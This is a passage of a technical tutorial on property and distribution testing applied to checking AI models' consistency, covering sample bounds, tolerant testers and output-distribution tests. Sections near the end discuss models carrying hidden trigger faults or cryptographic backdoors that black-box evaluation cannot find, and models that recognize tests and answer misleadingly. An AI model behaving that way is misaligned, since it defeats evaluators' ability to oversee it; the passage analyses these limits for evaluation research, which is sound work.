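If we set the right side equal to the failure probability η and solve for m, we get

m = ln(2/η) / (2t²).

An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence requires ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,500, checks. This number doesn't depend on the domain size N, but halving the permitted error quadruples it.

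Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a p near 1/2. The normal approximation uses the actual p, so estimating p to within 0.01 takes about 9,600 checks at p = 1/2 but only about 380 at p = 1%. An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful if p is 0.001, however. To estimate a small p to within a tenth of its value, the evaluator needs about 384/p checks, which is 384,000 when p is 0.001.

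### Equal violation rates, unequal distances

Under the negation rule, the distance is half the violation rate, so 18,500 checks are also enough to estimate the distance. Under an order rule, the violation rate only bounds the distance loosely. In the bail example with n yes/no features, let p be the violation rate for random edges and ε the distance. Any repair must change at least one end of every failing edge, and each row lies on n edges, so ε is at least p/2. The edge tester's guarantee implies that ε is at most np. With 300 features, these bounds differ by a factor of 600.

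The model that refuses bail exactly when offence 1 is absent is at distance 1/2 from monotone. A second model grants bail on all inputs except a scattered 1 in 300, no two of which are joined by an edge. Both models fail on about 1 edge in 300, but changing 1 answer in 300 would make the second model monotone. An evaluator could easily tell these two models apart by adding many offences at once, but a tolerant tester has to work for every function.

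### Exponential lower bounds

*Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for these three properties of yes/no functions, any non-adaptive tester needs many queries to distinguish functions within distance ε₁ of the property from those at least ε₂ away. This holds even when the gap between ε₁ and ε₂ stays constant as the number of features grows. For juntas, the bound is proved with ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.2.

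| Property | Meaning | Ordinary test | Tolerant test, lower bound | Tolerant test, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Adding a feature never lowers the answer | √n | 2^(n^(1/4)) | 2^(√n) |
| Unate | Each feature pushes the answer in one direction only | n | 2^(n^(1/4)) | 2^(√n) |
| k-junta | At most k of the n features matter | k^(3/2) | 2^(√k) | 2^(√k) |

The table gives query counts for non-adaptive testers at fixed thresholds and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including those in the exponents.

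The proof for juntas splits the n features at random into two halves, the control features and the action features, and hides the split from the tester. It then assigns each setting of the control features a bit b by coin flip. The function has two versions. Both return b when clearly fewer than half of the action features are set to "yes", and 0 when the number is very close to half. When clearly more than half are set to "yes", the first version returns b and the second returns the opposite of b. The first version is within 0.1 of a junta, because the function that always returns b depends only on the n/2 control features. The second is almost certainly at least 0.2 away from every junta on n/2 features.

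To distinguish the versions, a tester needs two inputs that agree on every control feature, one with clearly few action features set to "yes" and the other with clearly many. Such inputs differ in at least 0.07√n features, all of which must be action features. Each differing feature is an action feature with probability about 1/2, so any given pair of inputs works with probability at most 2^(−0.06√n). Since m queries form fewer than m² pairs, m must grow exponentially with √n.

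An adaptive tester would defeat this construction. Switching a control feature changes the answer almost half the time, while switching an action feature rarely does. The tester could therefore identify the action features first and then switch many of them together.

For monotonicity and unateness, the proof forms regions from random lists of features, as the lower bounds for ordinary monotonicity testing do. Each region has its own coin flip, and only about √n features are action features. Two inputs that differ in fewer than about n^(3/4) features are unlikely to differ in enough action features, while inputs that differ in more are unlikely to satisfy the same list. Chen, De and colleagues show that no other way of forming regions would improve this argument, so a bound closer to 2^(√n) needs a different construction.

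These results describe how the number of queries grows, but they rule out very little at realistic sizes. The junta proof rules out testers that make 2^(0.01√n) queries, which is only a million queries at about four million features. The running times of known algorithms are more discouraging. *Agnostic proper learning of monotone functions* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2023) gives an algorithm that estimates the distance from monotone to within ε in time 2^(√n/ε), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. With 300 features and ε at 0.1, the exponent is about 173.

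A rough estimate takes far fewer queries than a precise one. The algorithm in *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions*, by Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Waingarten (2019), distinguishes distance ε from distance √n · ε, up to logarithmic factors, with a number of queries polynomial in n and 1/ε. For n = 300 features, √n is about 17, so the method might distinguish a distance of 1% from one of 20% or 30%, but not from one of 2%.

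### Adaptive testers for juntas

Nadimpalli and Patel (2024), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*, found a non-adaptive junta tester whose query count matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a given set of k features, the closest junta returns the model's majority answer for each setting of those features. The model's distance from that junta is the average share of answers in the minority, so the tester has to estimate how lopsided the answers are as the other features vary.

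When there are about 2k features in all, the tester picks a random input and queries every input that differs from it in at most about √k features. It can use the same answers for every possible set of k features. A smaller neighbourhood wouldn't be enough, because the majority function, which returns whichever value most features have, is constant on most smaller neighbourhoods even though its answers split evenly overall. The size of the neighbourhood accounts for the 2^(√k) queries.

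Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, gave an adaptive tester that makes about 2^(k^(1/3)) queries for a constant gap, fewer than any non-adaptive tester needs for large k. To their knowledge, this was the first super-polynomial advantage of adaptive over non-adaptive testers for a natural tolerant testing problem on yes/no functions.

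The adaptive lower bounds remain far below that. Tal and Yuan (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, point out that even for thresholds of 0.01 and 0.49, nobody has proved that the number of queries must grow faster than a polynomial in k. They proved a lower bound of k^(log k), up to a constant in the exponent, for a harder task. The tester must decide whether some k features predict the answers with accuracy at least 1/2 + 1/k, or no k features do better than 1/2 + 1/(2k²). For k = 10, these accuracies are 60% and 50.5%. A quantum algorithm needs only polynomially many queries, but it has to query the function in superposition, which an ordinary interface to a model doesn't allow.

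Chen, De and colleagues knew of no adaptive algorithm for tolerant monotonicity testing and no adaptive lower bound specific to tolerance. Every tolerant tester is also an ordinary tester, so the lower bound of nearly √n queries that Chen and colleagues proved for ordinary testers in 2025 also applies to tolerant ones.

### Rules with cheap tolerance

For linear functions, the violation rate p nearly determines the distance ε when ε is small. Bellare and colleagues give the formula p = 3ε − 6ε² + 4s, where s is the probability that all three rows of a check are wrong. This probability is at most ε², the probability that the first two rows are wrong. If p is 2.96% and ε is small, ε must therefore lie between 0.99% and 1.01%.

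Suppose an evaluator wants to accept functions whose distance from linear is at most 1% and reject those whose distance is 2% or more. At most 3% of checks fail for the functions to be accepted, and at least 5.76% fail for those to be rejected. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 7,900 checks separate the two cases with 95% confidence, for inputs of any length. This method doesn't work for large distances, because a function further from linear can fail fewer checks.

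Tolerant testing of low-degree polynomials also takes few queries when the distances are small. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree on a large share of inputs, so a function close to one of them has a unique nearest polynomial. The tester in *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids* (2017) first rejects functions that are far from every low-degree polynomial, then estimates how far each remaining function is from its nearest one. Monotone functions can be much closer together, because changing a single answer often turns one into another.

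Testing order rules on a single series still takes a manageable number of queries. Parnas and colleagues applied their definitions to monotonicity and clustering, and their algorithms use a number of queries that is either polylogarithmic in the input size or independent of it. An evaluator can therefore estimate how far a long series of Everest forecasts is from monotone without reading most of it.

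A property that is easy to test is not always easy to test tolerantly. Fischer and Fortnow (2006), in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, constructed properties that an ordinary tester can check with a constant number of queries but a tolerant tester can't. For graphs stored as a table of vertex pairs, however, *On Efficient Distance Approximation for Graph Properties* (2020) reports that if the number of queries needed to test a property depends only on ε, so does the number needed to estimate a graph's distance from that property.

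### Small errors and wrong answers

With numerical answers, an evaluator also has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, and each choice defines a different property. Suppose Model P's probabilities for an event and its negation always sum to 110%. Model Q's probabilities sum to 100% for nine-tenths of the pairs, but for the remaining tenth it gives 100% to both the event and its negation.

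| Measure | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, gaps above 0.05 | 100% | 10% |
| Violation rate, gaps above 0.2 | 0% | 10% |
| Distance, gaps above 0.05 | 50% | 5% |
| Distance, gaps above 0.2 | 0% | 5% |
| Average change needed per answer for exact consistency | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model P looks ten times worse than Model Q at a threshold of 0.05, but perfect at 0.2. The last row shows distance measured by the size of the changes instead of their number, which *Testing k-Monotonicity* describes as more natural for real-valued functions. By this measure the models are equally inconsistent, though a user would probably find Q's errors more alarming.

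By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the same 18,500 checks estimate the failure rates at all thresholds simultaneously to within 0.01, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose a single threshold. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any score between 0 and 1, so if the size of a violation is scored on that scale, the checks also estimate its average to within 0.01.

Small permitted errors can add up. If a check on neighbouring dates allows a drop of 0.05 in a forecast that should never fall, the forecast can go from 0.9 to 0.1 in sixteen steps and still pass at every step. Comparing distant dates would reveal the drop.

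A tester that tolerates a few wrong answers may still be very sensitive to small errors in every answer. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) studies testers that receive every value with an error of up to some fixed size. Its tester for linear functions that depend on k of n features tolerates only errors smaller than the smallest nonzero coefficient divided by (nk)², up to a constant factor. With 300 features and k = 10, this divisor is nine million. Rounding values to whole percentages would introduce errors far above such a limit.

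### Intervals around a non-monotone model

An evaluator who has found a model to be slightly inconsistent may still want to use it. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, define an aligned model as one that has a desired property, such as predicting no longer survival at a later cancer stage. They leave the model unchanged and replace its predictions with intervals wide enough to contain a function that nearly has the property. For a prediction that should fall as some feature rises, the method works as follows:

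1. Replace each prediction f(x) with the interval from f(x) − λ⁻ to f(x) + λ⁺.
2. For each of n calibration records, change the feature to another value that occurs in the data. Count a failure if the interval at the higher value lies entirely above the interval at the lower value.
3. Choose the smallest total width λ⁻ + λ⁺ for which (failures + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, a risk level fixed in advance.

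The extra failure in step 3 allows for the next record failing. If all n + 1 records come from the same distribution in random order, the next one fails with probability at most α. This is the guarantee of conformal risk control, a general method for choosing the width of prediction sets.

A link to distance follows. Call the intervals ε-far if every monotone function leaves them on more than a share ε of inputs, and let ρ(ε) be the lowest probability with which a check fails on ε-far intervals. The overall failure probability is at most α, but it is also at least ρ(ε) times the probability that calibration produced ε-far intervals. Hence

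Pr(the intervals are ε-far) ≤ α/ρ(ε).

With α at 1% and ρ(ε) at 20%, this probability is at most 5%. If ρ(ε) is no larger than α, the bound is useless. Combining several checks into one raises ρ, but it uses up calibration records faster and usually requires wider intervals, because the combined check fails if any of its parts fails.

Overman and colleagues tried the method on several public datasets. One has 9,568 records from a power plant, where a higher exhaust vacuum should lower the prediction. They trained one model without this constraint and another with it, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. They also converted the intervals back into single predictions to compare accuracy.

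| Model | λ⁻ | λ⁺ | Failed checks | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0 | 0 | 75% | 10.19 |
| Intervals, α = 10% | 0.76 | 0.51 | 10% | 10.47 |
| Intervals, α = 5% | 1.61 | 1.09 | 5% | 11.42 |
| Intervals, α = 1% | 3.33 | 2.39 | 1% | 14.46 |
| Trained to be monotone | – | – | 0% | 16.21 |

The failure rates closely matched the chosen risk levels. The adjusted predictions were also more accurate than those of the model trained to be monotone, a result the paper calls fortuitous and unexpected.

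Larger models may still need such corrections. Overman and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network with fixed random hidden weights, trained on labels that contain a small systematic bias. A network too small to represent the bias can still have the desired property, but a large enough network learns the bias, and more data with the same bias doesn't remove it. This result is limited to a stylized model and requires biased labels.

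The intervals provide less protection than their name may suggest. They contain a nearly monotone function, but the model's predictions are as inconsistent as before, and a user who reads only the midpoints gains nothing. The monotonicity check doesn't use the true outcomes, so the intervals may not contain them. Very wide intervals satisfy the guarantee but give the user almost no information.

Rare violations also remain. Step 3 can't reach a risk level of one in a million with fewer than 999,999 calibration records, even if none of them fails. In the power-plant experiment, the 15% of records set aside for calibration could support a risk level no lower than about 0.07%. The guarantee covers only new records from the same distribution as the calibration data.

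## Violations that are rare in tests and common in use

The distance ε counts every row of the table equally, but users ask about some rows more often than others. In the ten-row Everest example, Model A was at distance 10% and Model B at 50%. Suppose 60% of users ask about 2031 and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine years. If we weight each row by how often users ask about it, the smallest repair of Model A keeps the answer for 2031 and raises all the others, which changes 40% of the answers users receive. The smallest repair of Model B changes the lower half of its table, which accounts for only 22%. By this measure, Model B is more consistent than Model A.

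Let D be a probability distribution over inputs. The distance under D is the smallest total probability of inputs whose answers must change for the function to obey the rule everywhere. If D is uniform, this is the ordinary distance.

### Testing under an unknown distribution

A distribution-free tester is not given the input distribution D. It can query any input and draw random inputs from D, much as an evaluator might take prompts from a usage log. Its guarantees must hold for every D, with distance measured under D.

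For some rules, this requires no extra queries. Under the negation rule, the evaluator draws a question from D and also queries its negation. A failing pair can be repaired by changing the answer to its less likely question, which has at most half the pair's total probability, so a check fails with probability at least 2ε, as before. The binary search test for a series of forecasts also works if the evaluator draws the starting date from D. In the proof, the series is repaired by changing only the forecasts for dates whose searches fail, so those dates must have total probability at least ε under any D.

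Linearity takes one more step. At a distance of 1% under D, the following procedure detects the fault with 95% probability:

1. Run eleven three-point checks on uniformly random inputs. They reject any function at ordinary distance 10% or more with 95% probability.
2. Draw 375 inputs x from D. For each one, pick a uniformly random y and reject if f(x) differs from f(x ⊕ y) − f(y).

If f passes step 1 because it is within 10% of some linear function, the two extra queries in step 2 recover that function's value at x with probability at least 80%, as we saw earlier. This holds for every x, so it doesn't matter which inputs are most likely under D. Each comparison in step 2 therefore fails with probability at least 0.8%. The whole test takes about 1,160 queries, whatever the input length. Fleming and Yoshida use the same approach for functions of real numbers. Halevy and Kushilevitz used it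 in 2003 for polynomials of degree d, with on the order of d² + d/ε queries.

When all inputs have equal weight and ε is fixed, about √n queries are enough to test monotonicity on the n-dimensional hypercube, but Halevy and Kushilevitz proved in 2005 that a distribution-free tester needs a number of queries exponential in n. Even with equal weights, almost √n queries are necessary. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (2025) shows that, for every c > 0, a tester needs about n^(1/2−c) queries at a fixed distance that doesn't depend on c. An earlier proof using multilevel Talagrand functions had left open whether the distance must shrink as c does.

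A construction with 300 features and 10 billion pairs of inputs shows how this can happen. In each pair, the small input has 100 features set to "yes", and the large input has the same 100 plus another 100 chosen at random. D spreads its probability evenly over these 20 billion inputs. The model answers 1 on the small inputs and 0 on the large ones, so every pair breaks the rule and the distance under D is 1/2.

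On other inputs, the model answers 1 if at least 150 features are "yes" and 0 otherwise, with two exceptions that hide the pairs. Inputs above a small input get 1, and inputs below a large input get 0. Both exceptions apply to inputs between the two members of a pair, which get 1 if they have at most 149 "yes" features and 0 if they have more. A second model is built the same way, except that none of its small inputs lies below any of its large ones, so its exceptions never conflict and the model is monotone.

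A tester could tell the models apart by drawing both inputs of a pair from D, but it would need about 170,000 samples for an even chance of success. It could also start from a small input and look for a 0 on the way up to the unknown partner, but it would have to guess 50 features, from 200 candidates, that all belong to the partner's extra 100. A guess succeeds about twice in 10¹⁹ attempts. Both methods become exponentially harder with more features. If all inputs are weighted equally, changing at most 2 in 10²⁰ of the faulty model's outputs would make it monotone, so an ordinary tester need not reject it.

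Linearity and monotonicity differ in how far the rest of the table determines a single value. A linear function's value at x follows from its values at almost any pair of inputs that sum to x. A monotone function's other values often don't determine its value at x, because both 0 and 1 may be consistent with them. A value that violates monotonicity may conflict with the values at only a few inputs, and samples from D may not show which inputs those are.

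Testing gets harder as the number of features grows. Halevy and Kushilevitz also gave a distribution-free monotonicity tester for d features with s ordered values each, which needs on the order of (2 log s)^d/ε queries. With a thousand values per feature, this is about 8,000/ε queries for three features and 10¹³/ε for ten.

### When the tester never sees real use

Before a model is released, an evaluator may have no log of real use to sample from. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) asks how badly the evaluator can then misjudge a model that fails on a set of trigger inputs. A test input is a trigger with probability p, and an input in actual use is a trigger with probability q. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and driven where it snows all winter.

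Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. The deployment risk is the average loss in actual use. The evaluator sees a model's answers to m independent test inputs and must estimate this risk without knowing whether the model is sound or faulty. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

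(qL/4)(1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 0.0001, q = 0.2, L = 1 and 1,000 test inputs, the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. If the sound model has no losses, the faulty one has a risk of 0.2, and an evaluator who has to cover both possibilities will have an error of at least 0.045 on one of them.

The reason is that all m test inputs miss the triggers with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. When this happens, both models give the same answers, so the evaluator must return the same estimate for both. The true risks differ by at least qL, so the two errors add up to at least qL. Averaged over the two models, the error is at least (qL/2)(1 − p)ᵐ. This bound is twice the paper's, or 0.09 in the example, and an evaluator can nearly achieve it by answering 0.1 whenever no trigger appears.

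The bound shrinks once m passes 1/p, when random testing begins to find triggers, falling to 0.018 at 10,000 test inputs and 0.0025 at 30,000. The factor q distinguishes this result from the elementary calculation of how many tests it takes to find a rare fault. If triggers were as rare in use as in tests, the bound at 1,000 test inputs would be only 0.00002, and missing the fault would hardly affect the average loss.

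An adaptive evaluator can choose any input instead of drawing from the test distribution. For this case Srivastava's bound is

(pL/4)(1 − mp),

which is also about 0.00002 in the example. It contains p because of how the proof hides the triggers. If the trigger set were fixed and simple, such as all prompts about snow, an adaptive evaluator could go straight to it. The proof therefore makes each input a trigger with probability p at random, much as we altered random rows in Model V. But then the inputs met in actual use also contain triggers at an average rate of p. For q to be much larger than p, actual use would have to favour the triggers, and nothing in a random draw makes it do so. The argument also needs actual use to be spread over many more inputs than the evaluator can query, since an evaluator who happened to query all the inputs that matter would know the risk exactly.

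Srivastava separately shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have a fault that no efficient black-box tester can find without secret information, but that someone with that information can trigger in every use.

These bounds depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that the faulty and sound models agree exactly outside the trigger set. A model that fails badly in snow may also drive a little differently in heavy rain. If the faulty model behaves differently on 1% of ordinary test inputs and the evaluator can recognize the difference, 300 tests will reveal the fault with 95% probability, however rare the triggers are. The paper's extension to faults that are harder to recognize on the triggers still assumes exact agreement everywhere else.

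The second assumption is that the evaluator never sees inputs from actual use. With q = 0.2, fourteen such inputs include a trigger with 95% probability, while about 30,000 test inputs are needed for the same probability. If even 1% of the test inputs come from actual use, about 1,430 are enough. An evaluator without any real inputs may still know that no input is more than, say, ten times as likely in use as in tests. Then q is at most 10p, and 30,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.1%. In the example q is 2,000 times p, so the evaluator would have to be badly wrong about actual use.

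The paper's claim that white-box access gets around the barrier also depends mostly on having real inputs. Srivastava considers a probe that inspects the model and guesses whether an input is a trigger. If the probe is right 95% of the time both on triggers and on other inputs, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.05, with 95% confidence, from about 49,000 inputs from actual use and as many from the test distribution. But by Hoeffding's inequality, an evaluator who could grade the answers to inputs from actual use would need only about 740 of them for the same guarantee, without any probe. The probe therefore helps mainly when nobody can grade those answers.

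The paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof of the white-box theorem still contains an abandoned calculation with a constant that was too small. The short argument above is an independent proof of the main bound for random test inputs. Srivastava stresses that the results concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have such triggers.

### Measuring distance within a rare set

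Once an evaluator knows of some violations, it is useful to look for what they have in common, but ordinary distance doesn't help with this. For example, let f(x) be 1 if x belongs to some rare set and 0 otherwise. If the set contains less than a fraction ε of all inputs, f is within distance ε of the function that always returns 0, so an ordinary tester may accept f as having any property that the constant function has.

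Chen, De and colleagues (2024), in *Relative-error monotonicity testing*, measure distance on the scale of the rare set instead. Let K be the number of inputs on which f returns 1. The relative distance from f to another function g is

(number of inputs on which f and g differ) / K.

If f returns 1 on a thousand of 2³⁰⁰ inputs and g returns 0 on a hundred of those but otherwise agrees with f, the relative distance is 10%. The paper's example of a rare set is the few candidate drugs with a desired property.

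The tester can query f at any input, and it also receives random members of the rare set. Without these samples, it might need a huge number of queries to find a single input where f is 1. Relative-error testing is still at least as hard as ordinary testing, because it requires much higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that every property with an efficient relative-error tester also has an efficient ordinary tester. They also show that some artificial properties need a constant number of queries in ordinary testing but exponentially many in relative-error testing.

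Their monotonicity tester is the edge tester, except that each edge starts at a random member of the set and changes one feature from "no" to "yes". In a monotone function, a member with k features set to "no" has 2ᵏ inputs at or above it, all of which must also return 1. So k can't exceed log₂ K, and each member has few edges to test. If a sampled member has many more "no" features than that, most inputs above it must return 0, and querying a few of them at random exposes the violation. On the order of (log K)/ε queries are enough, even if K is unknown. For a billion members among 2³⁰⁰ inputs and a relative distance of 10%, this is about 300 queries, ignoring constants.

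Larger jumps help in ordinary monotonicity testing but not here, because all the faults can lie between two adjacent layers of the hypercube, where inputs differ by a single feature. Non-adaptive testers need almost log K queries for a fixed ε. For adaptive testers, the 2024 paper proved a lower bound of about (log K)^(2/3). Chen and colleagues raised it to (log K)^(1 − c), for any constant c > 0, in the 2025 paper with the multilevel functions. When K is 2^(n/2), a relative-error tester therefore needs close to n queries, compared with about √n for an ordinary tester.

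Chen, Palit and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-error unateness testing*, found that about (log K)/ε queries are also enough for unateness. Their tester uses the members to determine, for most features, whether switching the feature to "yes" can raise or lower the answer. If a unate function returns 1 mostly on inputs where some feature is "yes", switching that feature to "yes" can never lower the answer. For some other properties, the query count doesn't depend on K. For k-juntas, and for the two properties in *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists* (2025), a relative-error tester needs essentially no more queries than an ordinary one. A conjunction returns 1 exactly when certain features all have required values, and a decision list applies the first matching rule from an ordered list.

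These papers don't discuss AI models. Applying them to consistency, by letting f(x) be 1 when check x fails, is our interpretation. The rare set then contains the violations, and random samples from it would have to come from a source of known violations, such as incident reports.

Suppose a model with 300 yes/no features fails exactly when 20 of them have particular values. A uniformly random check fails about once in a million times, so finding fifteen failures by random search would take about 16 million checks. But suppose an evaluator already has fifteen random failures. All fifteen have the same values for the 20 relevant features. Each of the other 280 features has the same value in all fifteen with probability 2⁻¹⁴, so there is a 98% chance that none of them does. In that case, the fifteen failures identify the trigger. If another 300 checks on random inputs with those 20 values all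 fail, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such inputs fail.

Actual incident reports are unlikely to be this informative. The testers need uniformly random members of the whole set, but people report the failures they notice and care about, and many reports may describe the same few inputs. An evaluator could easily mistake what the reporters have in common for the cause of the failures. The method also doesn't replace the initial search, because somebody has to find the first violations.

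### Functions that change during the test

All the testers above query a function that stays the same during the test. The adversary described earlier for linearity testing, which alters t answers after every query, comes from *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures*. An erasure deletes an answer, as when a model refuses to reply, and a corruption replaces it with a different one. The tester still has to judge the original function. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* gives the example of a navigation app that changes its congestion estimates in response to queries.

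For linearity, we saw that longer checks defeat such an adversary with few extra queries. But *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* proves that if the adversary can erase one answer per query, no number of queries is enough to test whether a series is sorted. In the series with swapped neighbours, each forecast contradicts only one other, so the adversary can erase that other forecast as soon as the tester has read the first. If it also erases neighbours in a sorted series, the tester sees the same pattern of gaps in both.

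*Property Testing with Online Adversaries* shows how slow an adversary must be for testing to remain possible. It allows t to be a fraction, such as one erasure for every hundred queries, and lets the adversary save up erasures for later. There is a sharp threshold at a rate proportional to ε. On the order of log(εN)/ε queries are enough if t is below a certain constant times ε, the same as with no adversary, but the tester can't succeed with any number of queries if t is above a larger constant times ε.

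A sorted series in which only εN random pairs of neighbours have been swapped shows roughly where the threshold comes from. About 2ε of the tester's queries hit a swapped forecast, and the adversary needs to erase something only when that happens. At ε = 1%, two erasures per hundred queries are therefore about enough to hide every contradiction. An adversary that can't save erasures for later is much weaker, and its threshold is close to 1. At a rate of 0.99, for example, one query in every hundred passes without an erasure, and the tester can then read the second half of a pair.

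The threshold also disappears if the tester can submit two queries at once and receive both answers before anything changes. The paper's pair tester compares dates that are a power of two apart and still needs only on the order of log(εN)/ε queries. Up to a constant factor, it can tolerate ε²N/log²(εN) changes between one pair of queries and the next, or about 3,800 for a billion dates and ε = 5%. It also works for any rule about neighbouring values, such as a limit on how much a forecast may change from one date to the next.

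More complex rules are harder to test against the adversary. For polynomials of degree d > 1 modulo 2, a tester needs at least on the order of (log t)^d queries, compared with log t for linear functions, because the adversary can predict the remaining queries in a check once the tester has made some of them. According to Arora and colleagues, no reasonable property, including linearity, is testable when t is very large.

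The online adversary only partly describes a model that recognizes tests. The adversary reacts to queries, so the answer to the first query always comes from the original function. A model that recognizes a test from the wording of a prompt can give a misleading answer to the first query, and it doesn't need to change or remember anything between queries. It is a fixed function whose inputs include the signs of a test, and its faulty answers lie in rows that the evaluator's prompts rarely reach. Srivastava's setting, with a small p and a large q, describes such a model better. The online adversary better fits a model that sees several of a check's questions in one conversation, or a provider that adjusts its system during an audit.

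## Testing models whose outputs are random

So far, each row of the model's table has held one fixed answer, but most language models generate answers randomly, one token at a time. At each position, they compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary and draw one according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so each row of the table now holds a probability distribution over answers, and a query returns one sample from it.

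Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, a yes-or-no question about whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. It answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to one wording and 94.8% of the time to a nearly identical one, based on 168,700 answers to each. The second wording adds dots to the initials, but in one place the paper also words the question slightly differently, so the dots alone may not explain the change.

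### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. For a finite number of outcomes, it equals

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes i. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For the two questions about Fisher it is 0.078. In this section, ε-far means at total variation distance at least ε.

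Canonne (2023), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, shows that when a test has to tell P from Q using a single sample, its probabilities of a false alarm and of missing a difference add up to at least 1 − d(P, Q). For the Fisher questions, the sum is at least 0.922, hardly better than the 1 that blind guessing achieves. With about 350 answers to each wording, a test can detect the difference with 95% probability at a false-alarm rate of 5%, by the normal approximation.

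### Counting collisions

Suppose we ask a model to name a random day of the year and want to know whether it picks all 365 days equally often. This is uniformity testing with k = 365 outcomes. Estimating every day's probability takes on the order of k/ε² samples, but we can test uniformity with fewer by counting collisions, which are pairs of samples that name the same day.

Two samples from P agree with probability

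Σ P(i)² = 1/k + Σ (P(i) − 1/k)².

The uniform distribution has the lowest possible collision probability, 1/k. If P is ε-far from uniform, the differences |P(i) − 1/k| add up to at least 2ε. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so it is at least 4ε²/k. The collision probability is therefore at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. The tester draws m samples, compares every pair, and rejects if the share of pairs that agree is above (1 + 2ε²)/k.

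If we draw m samples from a uniform distribution over k outcomes, we expect about M = m²/(2k) collisions, give or take √M. A distribution that is ε-far from uniform adds at least 4ε²M collisions on average. This excess is detectable once it is a few times √M, so M must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, which makes m on the order of √k/ε². The number of collisions varies more when the distribution is not uniform, which complicates the proof, but Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues proved in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) that this many samples is enough. Paninski had already shown in 2008 that no tester can reduce the number of samples by more than a constant factor.

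To see why √k samples are needed, suppose a second model picks uniformly from a secret half of the outcomes, chosen at random. As long as no outcome repeats, both models produce a random list of different outcomes, so a tester can't tell them apart. Among m samples from the second model, the probability of any repeat is at most about m²/k. That probability has to reach 1/3 before a tester can be right two-thirds of the time on both models, so m must be at least about √(k/3).

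For 365 days, this argument requires at least 12 samples to distinguish a uniform model from one that uses only 182 of the days. With 23 samples, the uniform model already produces a repeat about half the time (the birthday paradox), so one repeat is weak evidence against uniformity. With 100 samples there are 4,950 pairs, and we expect 13.6 collisions from the uniform model and 27.2 from the 182-day model, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 5.2. Rejecting uniformity at 20 or more collisions keeps both error probabilities below 10%, even though most of the days never appear in the sample. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 1,900 samples to detect a distance of 0.1 instead of 0.5, compared with 36,500 to estimate every probability.

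### Known and unknown references

Identity testing compares the model with a known distribution, whose probabilities the tester can look up. Closeness testing compares two unknown distributions using samples from both. A tolerant version of either test must also accept distributions that differ slightly. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of samples needed for each. The table shows how this number grows with k for a fixed ε, leaving out constants. The last column is for texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, of which there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴.

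| Comparison | Samples | 365 outcomes | 20-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a known distribution | √k | 19 | 10⁴⁷ |
| Between two unknown distributions | k^(2/3) | 51 | 4 × 10⁶² |
| Tolerant, either kind | k/log k | 62 | 4 × 10⁹¹ |

The last row applies when the two thresholds differ by a constant factor, such as accepting at 0.05 and rejecting at 0.1. With a smaller tolerance, the usual order of samples can be enough. A tester that compares outputs with a known distribution and rejects at ε₂ can then accept distances up to the smaller of 1/√k and ε₂/k^(1/4). For 10,000 outcomes and ε₂ = 0.1, this allows a distance of about 0.01. For 20-token texts, it allows about 10⁻⁴⁷, which is effectively zero.

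Real answers are longer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) mentions a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and answers of 250 tokens, which makes about 10¹²⁷⁷ possible outcomes. But these bounds are for the worst case, in which the reference spreads its probability over all possible strings, almost all of them gibberish. Canonne and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the reference, after removing its least likely outcomes up to a total probability of about ε. If 1,000 answers carry nearly all the probability, as they might for a short factual question, the bound is at most about √1,000/ε², or 3,200 samples at ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants. An open-ended question may have far too many likely answers for counting collisions to work.

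### Reducing text to a score

The usual solution is to replace each text with a simpler value, such as "yes" or "no", or a toxicity score between 0 and 1. With two possible outcomes, the total variation distance is the difference between two percentages, and detecting a distance of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, however long the texts are. Scores require slightly more samples if we divide them into a few ranges.

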